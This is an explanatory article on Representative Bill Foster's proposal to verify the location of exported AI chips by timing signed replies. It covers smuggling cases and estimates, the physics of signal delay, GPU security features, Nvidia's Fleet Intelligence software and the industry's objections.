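# Bill Foster's case for verifying the location of advanced AI chips

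## Foster's background and the smuggling he wants to stop

Bill Foster is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Illinois and a former particle physicist. Since May 2025 he has argued that the approximate location of the most powerful AI chips can be verified, that most of these chips already contain the necessary parts, and that the United States should use this to catch smuggling to China. US law forbids selling many of these chips to Chinese buyers, but the government has few ways to track a chip after it leaves the country.

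Foster made his opening case in a 5 May interview, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He announced a bill to check that exported chips are where their licences allow them to be and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He said smuggling was "not an imaginary future problem" and that the United States would one day discover the Chinese military designing weapons with large arrays of chips. Some of the reports he relied on were not public. Ten days later, he and colleagues from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require the location check but only a study of the start-up lock. He discussed the engineering on 31 May in his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately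 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told a reporter that representatives of Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, had privately agreed that tracking them was feasible.

### Which chips may not go to China, and how they get there

An advanced AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers need thousands of them working together to train a large AI model, and many more to run it for the public. Manufacturers build them into servers, typically eight in each. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls that limit who may buy the chips.

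Whether a chip in a Chinese data centre is contraband depends on its model and when it arrived, because US export rules have changed several times. In October 2022 BIS restricted all chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia then sold China somewhat slower models, the A800 and H800, until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023 to block those too. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress that the H100, which appears in many smuggling cases, has never been legal to sell in China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules, but it relented in July. In January 2026 BIS began to allow licensed sales to China of some stronger chips, with a 25 percent fee. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the new rule could give China the computing power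 of nearly 900,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips (CNAS 2026).

Diversion means moving a lawfully sold chip to a country or user that is not allowed to have it. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the usual method starts with a shell company in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia. Setting one up online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars. The shell company orders the chips as if for its own use and re-exports them to China, sometimes labeled as goods such as tea or toys.

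Some smugglers do not use foreign shell companies. In October 2024 a firm called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each made to hold up to eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million, on the assurance that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The Wire China traced the shipment from a Lenovo distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. In another case, according to the Justice Department, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN".

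BIS sees very little of this. In 2025 CNAS counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The bureau had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases. It relies on exporters to screen their buyers, but the law gives exporters little reason to look hard, since only a wilful violation is a crime. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after sale. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Reuters that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting". Location checks would at least separate the chips abroad that are very probably where they should be from those worth investigating.

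### How much smuggling there is

The largest criminal case so far concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. Most headlines cited about $2.5 billion, the total that a front company in Southeast Asia spent on purchases from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that a smaller amount, at least $510 million worth of servers, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Foster gave his interview and introduced his bill during those same weeks.

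Prosecutors allege that the men filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China, in order to satisfy auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. There is no verdict yet. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. One of the other two men is a fugitive.

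Much of the remaining evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Most of that hardware may have stayed where it belonged. The suspicion rests on Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported that the company's ownership was opaque and possibly tied to China. The same report documents other routes, with much smaller totals. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023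 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in public records, so its report is better evidence for the routes than for the volume.

Estimates of the yearly volume come from a model that Fist and Erich Grunewald built for CNAS. For 2024 it gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used press reports of sellers and order sizes and extrapolated to unreported cases. One of their supporting arguments, that Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue was a sign of re-export to China, is weak. NBC Miami reported that the share reflects where customers are billed, and that less than 2 percent of revenue came from products shipped to Singapore.

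The research group Epoch AI reworked the model in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (with 90 percent confidence, between 66,000 and 440,000) and 280,000 in 2025 (between 110,000 and 751,000). Because the chips differ in computing power, Epoch AI also gives the total through the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents, which is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

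Smuggling of tens of thousands of chips a year looks likely, but a figure of several hundred thousand is much less certain. The cases of diversion that Epoch AI lists add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from Super Micro, where the evidence is an untried indictment, and Megaspeed, where it is a discrepancy in an inventory. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a rate it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its second method, which counts sellers inside China, borrows heavily from the CNAS model, so its agreement with CNAS is not independent confirmation.

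Nvidia long denied that its AI chips were being smuggled. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", its chief executive Jensen Huang told Bloomberg on 17 May 2025, in an interview reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). He pointed out that the company's newest system weighs nearly two tonnes. But that system is a rack of 72 GPUs, and smugglers can move ordinary servers and loose boards. After the Super Micro charges, Nvidia changed its argument. A spokesperson told Axios that diverted computers were "a losing proposition across the board", since Nvidia gives them no service or support.

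On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on his earlier denials, he answered, "It was not a lie", saying he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. But he also testified that he had learned of a government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after its inspectors thought Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Huang therefore knew of an open investigation when he made his denial in May 2025, about a month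 before Nvidia stopped those sales. His testimony settles that smuggling happens, but he gave no figure for its scale.

### Why Foster thinks it matters

Foster's argument starts with computing power. In his May 2025 talk, he imagined that everyone already had the software for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies chips, so the number of copies a country can run depends on how many chips it has. On this view, chips stay important even if the best software leaks or rivals reproduce it. More efficient programs would let each chip run more copies, but every country that had them would get the same benefit, and the one with more chips would stay ahead.

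The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted by CNAS). Chinese buyers' willingness to pay for smuggled chips is evidence against the claim, made by some American firms, that China has advanced technology of its own and would not want to depend on theirs. It is harder to answer the objection that a Chinese company can rent American chips in another country. A location check would not detect this, because the chips would not have moved. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its totals because US rules generally permit them. Senator Tim Scott complained about the rentals in his opening statement at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

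Foster argues that democracies can limit the supply of advanced chips. By his count, six or eight countries hold the choke points of chip production, the stages with few or no alternative suppliers. He names the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the light-sensitive chemicals that come from Japan, and he also mentions South Korea, France and Germany. He argues that these countries share a responsibility to keep the technology from China, Russia and Iran. He also wants them to govern it jointly, because he does not think the rest of the free world will accept the United States alone deciding who gets chips.

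The choke points slow China down but don't shut it out. Huawei designs AI chips and has them made partly in China. In mid-2025, CNAS estimated that the best banned American chip had two to three times the performance of the best Chinese one. That gap makes smuggling worthwhile, but it also means China would still have considerable computing power even if smuggling stopped completely.

Foster then asks how anyone would know that a chip had gone missing. In his example, Nvidia inspected a new data centre in Singapore and found everything in order, but when its staff returned a week or two later, the building was empty. He calls such cases famous but gives no name or date. The closest documented case happened in Malaysia. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, an order worth $120 million. According to CNAS, citing the technology news site The Information, a broker helped the buyer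 set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented data centre space to house the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

The details differ from Foster's account, but his inference holds either way. An inspector learns where the chips are on one day, and the owner can move them the next. If the prosecutors in the Super Micro case are right about the dummy servers, an inspector who reads serial numbers off stickers may be looking at an empty shell even on the day of the visit. Foster wants a check that the authorities can repeat as often as they like and that only the chip itself can pass. A trusted device would send the chip a query and time the reply.

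### The chip Foster conceived

Foster asks people to trust him on engineering partly because of his career before politics. *Science and Technology*, a page from his congressional office, describes him as the only PhD physicist in Congress, with 24 years at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago. In the press release for the Chip Security Act, *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), he called himself "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist".

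The chip is the QIE, short for charge integrator and encoder. In certain detectors, a passing particle produces a faint flash of light, which a photomultiplier tube turns into a pulse of electric current. The total charge in the pulse shows how much energy the particle left behind. Pulses vary enormously in size and arrive constantly, so the electronics must measure the faintest and the strongest equally well without pausing. Yarema, Foster and colleagues (1992) describe an early version in *A Pipelined Multiranging Integrator and Encoder ASIC for Fast Digitization*. The chip splits each pulse into ten currents, each half as strong as the one before, and collects them on ten capacitors. Comparators find the capacitor whose voltage falls in the readable range, which gives the scale of the pulse, and a converter then measures that voltage precisely. Four sets of these circuits take turns, so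 the chip can deliver a new measurement every 16 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

Tom Zimmerman, a Fermilab engineer and co-author of that paper, writes in *QIE10-11 Readout Chip Development* (2014) that Foster conceived the QIE in 1989 for a detector at a planned American collider, and that he himself designed the first fully functional chip in 1995. Later versions went into detectors at Fermilab and at CERN, the European laboratory, and all of them still split the current.

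Bill Foster's campaign website gives him more credit than Zimmerman's history does. It says he led the team that designed the chip in the early 1990s and that "Bill's design" is in use today. He may well have led the team, a point Zimmerman's history does not cover. But according to the website, Foster moved on to particle accelerators in 1994, the year before the first fully working version. "Chip designer" is a fair title for someone who had the original idea and worked on the early circuits, but it shouldn't be taken to mean that he designed the finished QIE, let alone a modern processor.

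His experience does bear on the part of his proposal that depends on speed. The early QIE had 16 nanoseconds for each measurement, in which light travels less than five metres. The location check he describes allows the chip ten microseconds to answer, some 600 times as long. A person who has worked on electronics of that kind can judge what such timing demands. His work on the QIE is much less relevant to the security of a GPU, because the QIE held no secrets and did not have to resist attackers. A GPU's security depends on whether an attacker who has the chip could extract its secret key or alter its built-in software. As an outsider, Foster has to rely on documents for those questions. He told his audience in May 2025 that he had spent "more time than I really should have" looking through the manuals of Nvidia and others to see whether his plan would work.

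## How a chip can prove its location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly enough must be close to the sender. Foster's check also uses a secret number inside the chip to prove that the right chip sent the answer. He described a version that works inside a data centre, while Reuters and several think tanks have described one that works over the internet, from hundreds of kilometres away.

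### The check inside a data centre

The version Foster set out in May 2025 needs a trusted device near the chips, which he calls a sentinel module. The authorities know where the module is and trust that nobody has altered it. The module sends a GPU a cryptographic challenge, which is a fresh random number. The GPU signs the number with its secret key, and others can check the signed answer but can't produce it without the key. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier answer is useless. The module measures the round-trip delay, the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer.

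The key sits in the hardware root of trust, a protected part of the chip that Foster says all high-end GPUs have. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a paper on the security of Nvidia's GPUs, each chip has its own key fused into the hardware and a certificate that identifies it as a genuine Nvidia product.

The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between the module and the GPU:

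distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Foster allows 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Light covers 3 km in that time, so the GPU can be at most 1.5 km away, or 0.93 mile, which agrees with his figure of one mile. Light is about a third slower in glass, so over optical fibre the limit is about 1 km. Any time the GPU spends computing makes it seem farther away than it is.

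Foster thinks an iPhone would make a good, cheap sentinel. A trusted organisation would manage it, so that nobody at the data centre could replace its software, and an optical fibre would connect it to the building's main network. Satellites would locate the phone, with an advertised accuracy of 100 metres. The phone would then challenge each GPU that is supposed to be there, one at a time. Checking 100,000 GPUs at 10 microseconds each would take one second.

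### Whether a GPU can answer in ten microseconds

Foster's physics is right, but ten microseconds is a very short time for a digital signature. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the full identity check of a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. A signal could travel 174,000 km and back in that time, so the delay wouldn't show where on Earth the GPU was. The measurement includes work by the server's central processor (CPU), so the GPU's own signature must have taken less time, but the figures don't show how much less.

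Faster cryptography doesn't solve the problem by itself. *TNIC* (2025) describes an experimental network card that authenticates messages with a shared secret key, which is much faster than using an ordinary signature. Moving the data to and from the card took 16 microseconds, about 70 percent of the total time. The card is not a GPU, but the result suggests that the connections inside a server could use up Foster's time allowance before any cryptography begins.

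The verifier could subtract the time it expects the chip to need, but a cheat who did the computation faster could then use the time saved to hide extra distance. For this reason *GDB* (2010), a paper on this kind of protocol, requires the processing time to be negligible. Ordinary variation in timing also makes the distance estimate less precise. In the *EnclaveX* runs the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), long enough for light to travel 4,700 km and back.

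Cryptographers found a better solution decades ago, called distance-bounding protocols, which keep the signature out of the timed part. Brands and Chaum introduced the earliest in 1993, according to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), which distinguishes a timed "fast phase" from untimed "slow phases". *Protocol Analysis with Time* (2020) gives the steps, which would work like this for a GPU. Before the clock starts, the GPU picks a secret random number and sends the verifier a commitment to it, which hides the number for now but prevents the GPU from changing it later. The verifier then starts the clock and sends a random number of its own. The GPU combines the two numbers bit by bit, which a simple circuit can do in nanoseconds, and returns the result, which stops the clock. Afterwards the GPU opens the commitment by revealing its number and signs a record of the exchange, taking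 as long as it needs.

Brands and Chaum wanted to stop an outsider near the verifier from impersonating an honest device somewhere else. A smuggler, however, owns the device. If he could learn the secret number before the timed exchange, an accomplice close to the module could send the fast reply and the distant GPU could sign later. Brands and Chaum left this kind of collusion as an open problem. To prevent it with AI chips, the protected hardware would have to keep the secret number inside and send the fast reply itself.

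Foster did not describe this separation in his talk. In his version, the GPU signs within the ten microseconds, and he said data centre networks could get the information out of it in less than one microsecond. That looks optimistic, but his argument doesn't need such a tight limit. An answer within 100 microseconds would still put the GPU within 15 km of the module. For a module in Singapore, that is more than enough to show the GPU is not in China.

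### Checking from another city or country

In the long-distance version, a trusted server elsewhere on the internet, called a landmark server, challenges the chip and times the answer as the sentinel module does. Reuters quoted Tim Fist, the think-tank engineer, as saying that this would give a general, country-level location. Nvidia has since developed location software that also uses communication delays.

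Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds. Light travels 1,500 km in that time, so the chip is at most 750 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. This test could not rule out Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but that hardly matters for detecting smuggling to China.

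The server has to measure the signal delay. In *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip which measures its own distance from well-known servers is easy to fool, because its owner can put it in a private data centre with impostor servers. To prevent that, the chip would also have to authenticate the servers.

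Real internet traffic is slower than the Singapore example assumes, because it takes detours and waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an example with real delays. The nearest landmark server is in Osaka, and a signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and therefore not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. The chip could then be almost anywhere in East Asia, and the authorities would have reason to investigate.

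The result depends on which signal speed the verifier assumes. Radio and laser links through air or space can be faster than fibre, so only the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, gives a limit that no technology can beat. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's limit grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier could no longer clear the honest chip in Tokyo. IAPS tested this stricter standard on real delay measurements and thought it might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. The fibre standard is more practical, but it assumes that the smuggler has no faster link. A landmark server in Tokyo itself would remove most of the difficulty.

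Locations near China's border are harder to verify for the same reason. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so even a server in the same city would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. One millisecond of queueing or computing would make the test inconclusive, while a test in Singapore can tolerate more than ten milliseconds of such delay. An implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and based partly on interviews with seven professors, therefore recommends placing landmark servers more densely near restricted countries. These locations matter because one of the smuggling routes that C4ADS documented runs through Vietnam.

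### Fast answers and slow ones

A chip's owner can delay its answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast, correctly signed answer proves that the chip is nearby, provided that the key is still secret and the server can be trusted. A slow answer might come from a smuggled chip, or from one that is where it should be but has a bad connection. If no answer arrives, a firewall may simply have blocked the challenge, as firewalls usually do unless someone changes their settings.

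Some legitimate connections are very slow. IAPS gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Repeating the measurement helps with temporary congestion, which can lengthen a delay but never shorten it below the physical minimum. Under the implementation outline, each server would therefore send around 20 signals and keep only the fastest result. Results would also be compared over hours or days before a chip was treated as suspicious. Repetition doesn't help with a permanent detour, which delays every signal.

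A smuggler gains little by delaying a chip's response if the chip should have responded quickly from its declared location. The delay widens the circle of possible locations, perhaps until it covers the whole globe, and AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a result could itself be a red flag. Near a border, however, a small delay that looks like ordinary network congestion may be enough to leave the chip's location ambiguous.

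A more ambitious system would estimate the chip's position by combining its distances from several landmark servers. It would be more informative but also easier to deceive. In a 2010 experiment cited by IAPS, attackers added delays to signals and shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This attack doesn't work against the simple limit, because extra delay can only widen the circle in which the chip could be.

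Engineers can also calibrate the system by measuring the delays between landmark servers and using the results to convert delay into distance. This gives smaller circles than the fibre-speed limit does, because it allows for normal detours and queues. But the smaller circles are statistical estimates, and a smuggler with a private fibre line could make a chip seem closer than it is by avoiding shared traffic. The fibre-speed limit would still hold, because light travels no faster in a private cable.

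### Measured accuracy

The best recent measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud companies and timed connections to them from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement devices whose locations are registered. Timings from 168 of these devices placed an Nvidia B200 server within 44 km of its declared data centre. An older V100 was placed within 270 km of its declared site. In both tests, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried.

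The results were much worse with fewer landmarks. For a server in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay had usable delays to only 30 fixed points, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. It excluded nine of the 11 false locations, but not Reykjavik. In the B200 measurement, one of the original 169 devices reported a delay too short to be physically possible from its registered location. The researchers concluded that the registration was wrong and discarded the device. A real system would need reliable locations for its own servers.

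An accuracy of 44 km, or even 270 km, is easily enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but the hosts in these tests were cooperative. In the B200 test, the devices timed a connection to an open port on the server rather than a signed answer from the GPU. Most GPUs can't communicate directly with a landmark server and rely on the CPU in their own server to pass messages along. If that CPU answers the timed signal without involving the GPU, the delay shows only where the CPU is, and the system needs some other assurance that the GPU is in the same machine.

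Good coverage would cost less per year than many single shipments of smuggled chips. IAPS estimated in 2024 that at most several dozen landmark servers would be enough to monitor for smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range for the whole network.

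### Why not use GPS?

GPS is far more precise, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it, and those signals are easy to fake. IAPS cites an attack that cost about $200. The signals are also too weak to pass reliably through data centre walls. An internet address is no better as evidence, because a chip's owner can appear to be in another country by sending traffic through a relay there. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections as the most feasible method, though with significant shortcomings.

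Foster's iPhone would still depend on satellites, but it would be the only device in the building that needed to be in contact with them. Somebody would have to put it where it had reception and run a fibre from there to the network. If the phone relied on ordinary GPS, a smuggler could move it to China with the GPUs and feed it false signals. Every GPU would then respond within ten microseconds and pass the check. Foster mentions satellites that communicate with the phone, as in an emergency call, but he did not discuss how hard it would be to deceive them. Landmark servers could provide a separate safeguard by timing the phone's own replies, because a phone in Shenzhen could not reply to Singapore in 5 milliseconds.

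### Stolen keys and silent chips

Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer on behalf of a GPU in China. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the key's protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone who physically has the chip, and that laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key. Every chip has a different key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for each one, which is a serious obstacle for someone moving thousands of GPUs unless the method becomes cheap.

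Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences, which a thief cannot simply copy. Their test program makes parts of the GPU race one another and records the finishing order. It identified the right chip among 24 H200s in 98.8 percent of single attempts, and every time when they took the better of two runs. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. So this test could confirm which chip is responding, but it is too slow to serve as the timed response.

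No version of the check works on a chip that is switched off or disconnected. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing cannot detect diversion while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when a shell company would normally send them on to China. The diversion would show up later if the new owner connected the chips to the internet and let them respond, but the owner has good reason not to. Under the implementation outline, owners would report when they resell chips or retire them, so that the authorities know when to expect no response. Without such records, a smuggled GPU running in a closed network in China cannot be distinguished from one still in its box in a Malaysian warehouse, because neither responds to a landmark server.

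## Whether chips already on sale can do it

Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track exported chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia's documents mostly support this for the H100 and later chips, which have the key, the signing ability and the protected firmware that his check needs. But Nvidia's location software works only for customers who choose to install it, which a smuggler would not do.

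### What the check needs from a chip

To take part, a chip needs a unique secret key, the ability to sign messages with it, firmware (built-in software) that the owner can't replace, and a connection to the server that times the answer. A chip's generation mostly determines which of these it has. The A100 is from Nvidia's Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 are from Hopper, and the B200 and B300 are from Blackwell. Vera Rubin came after Blackwell.

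Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have the fused secret key. In Blackwell GPUs, no software, firmware or host computer ever has access to the private key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

These GPUs also already sign messages. In a procedure called attestation, a GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the results, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which lets customers process secret data in somebody else's data centre without trusting the operator. Nvidia describes the H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing, which implies that the A100 does not. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supporting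 it. Foster's check would have the GPU sign a random number rather than a report on its settings, which is if anything simpler.

The firmware is also hard to replace. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start up only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. A smuggler therefore can't substitute firmware that reports false information about the chip. Only Nvidia can add a location check, so Foster's plan depends on the company's cooperation or on a law that compels it. Owners of chips already in use could still avoid the check by never installing the update and continuing to run the older firmware, which Nvidia also signed.

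The network connection is the weakest part, because it runs through the server's CPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that a GPU can't run confidential computing by itself, so protecting that route on Hopper requires a CPU with matching protections. Intel and AMD include these only in certain models. Blackwell is more flexible. According to an Nvidia installation guide, the company's monitoring software can check the signature of a Blackwell GPU that is not in confidential-computing mode, while Hopper GPUs run the same software without a signature check.

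Hopper chips can nevertheless do a basic location check. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype already works on the H100. To turn it into a product, Nvidia would have to write a firmware update that answers challenges automatically, restrict how that code interacts with the rest of the chip, and add software to communicate with the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that the method could be in place in about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates software-based delay checks as feasible in the near term, but concludes that highly tamper-resistant versions built into the hardware still need research.

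Foster was right that much of the technology is in the chips. But he overstated the evidence in one respect when he called it "readily available", because no manufacturer was selling a finished version that could withstand an owner determined to cheat.

### Software for willing customers

Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company was already tracking the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The example shows that tracking a huge fleet of chips is practical. It is much weaker evidence that a smuggler's chips could be tracked, because Google owns the chips and has no reason to hide their location.

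In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software and had been demonstrating it privately for some months. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services, and Reuters' sources said it could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, because they have more security features for attestation, and was looking at options for Hopper and Ampere.

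This is close to the long-distance check that Foster's allies describe, and it came from the company best placed to know whether its chips could do it. But the update was to be optional and meant mainly to help customers monitor their own chips' performance. In its public announcement that month, Nvidia called the service opt-in and read-only, and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a product's security).

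The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which displays them on a dashboard. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, the service also checks signed reports from the GPUs, daily or on demand, according to Nvidia. That check confirms that a GPU is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware, but not where the GPU is.

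Fleet Intelligence sorts machines by place into what Nvidia calls compute zones. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the user guide, the zone is a label that the agent passes to the service, and a machine whose agent sends no label appears as "Unassigned". According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, the operator chooses the label when enrolling the machine and can later overwrite or erase it, so an operator in Shenzhen could type "Singapore". The zones therefore may not show that the software can detect where the hardware is, which is what Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took them to mean.

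Nvidia (2026) says the agent monitors power, temperature, memory, network use and errors, among other things, but doesn't list location or signal delay. Nvidia's servers could still time their connections to the agent, as the official described to Reuters, but the published documentation for Fleet Intelligence doesn't describe such a check. The product therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia has deployed one.

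A dishonest owner has even easier ways to avoid being tracked. The manual gives commands for stopping the agent, withdrawing a machine from the service and collecting data offline. These options are sensible in a maintenance tool, but they make it useless for locating machines that their owner wants to hide.

A check for enforcement would instead have to put the code that answers the challenge in the signed firmware, where the owner can't edit it, and have the GPU sign with its fused key. A landmark server that the owner doesn't control would have to do the timing. The law would also have to set some consequence for owners who refuse to answer.

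Confidential computing is a good starting point for this, since Nvidia designed it assuming that a data centre's operator might be hostile. But Nertney and Mandakolathur say it does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks, so the weakness that Tee and Happel identified remains.

### The industry's objection and Nvidia's private answer

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, said that members opposed smuggling but could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

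"Untested" is the best supported of the three adjectives, because beyond a prototype and a private demonstration, there has been no trial on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. "New" is fair for GPUs, although the method of timing a reply dates from 1993. "Potentially infeasible" is hard to defend after December 2025, at least for a rough check on Blackwell chips, because a leading member of the association had built one by then. The bill would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

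Trade associations had earlier argued in a letter that the technology should first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a Catch-22. The objection has some merit, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. A trial on several thousand exported chips would be a reasonable answer to both sides, and would show how often honest data-centre operators fail the check.

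MIT Technology Review published an interview with Foster on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports him saying that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said, "They never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America gives the same version of the interview.

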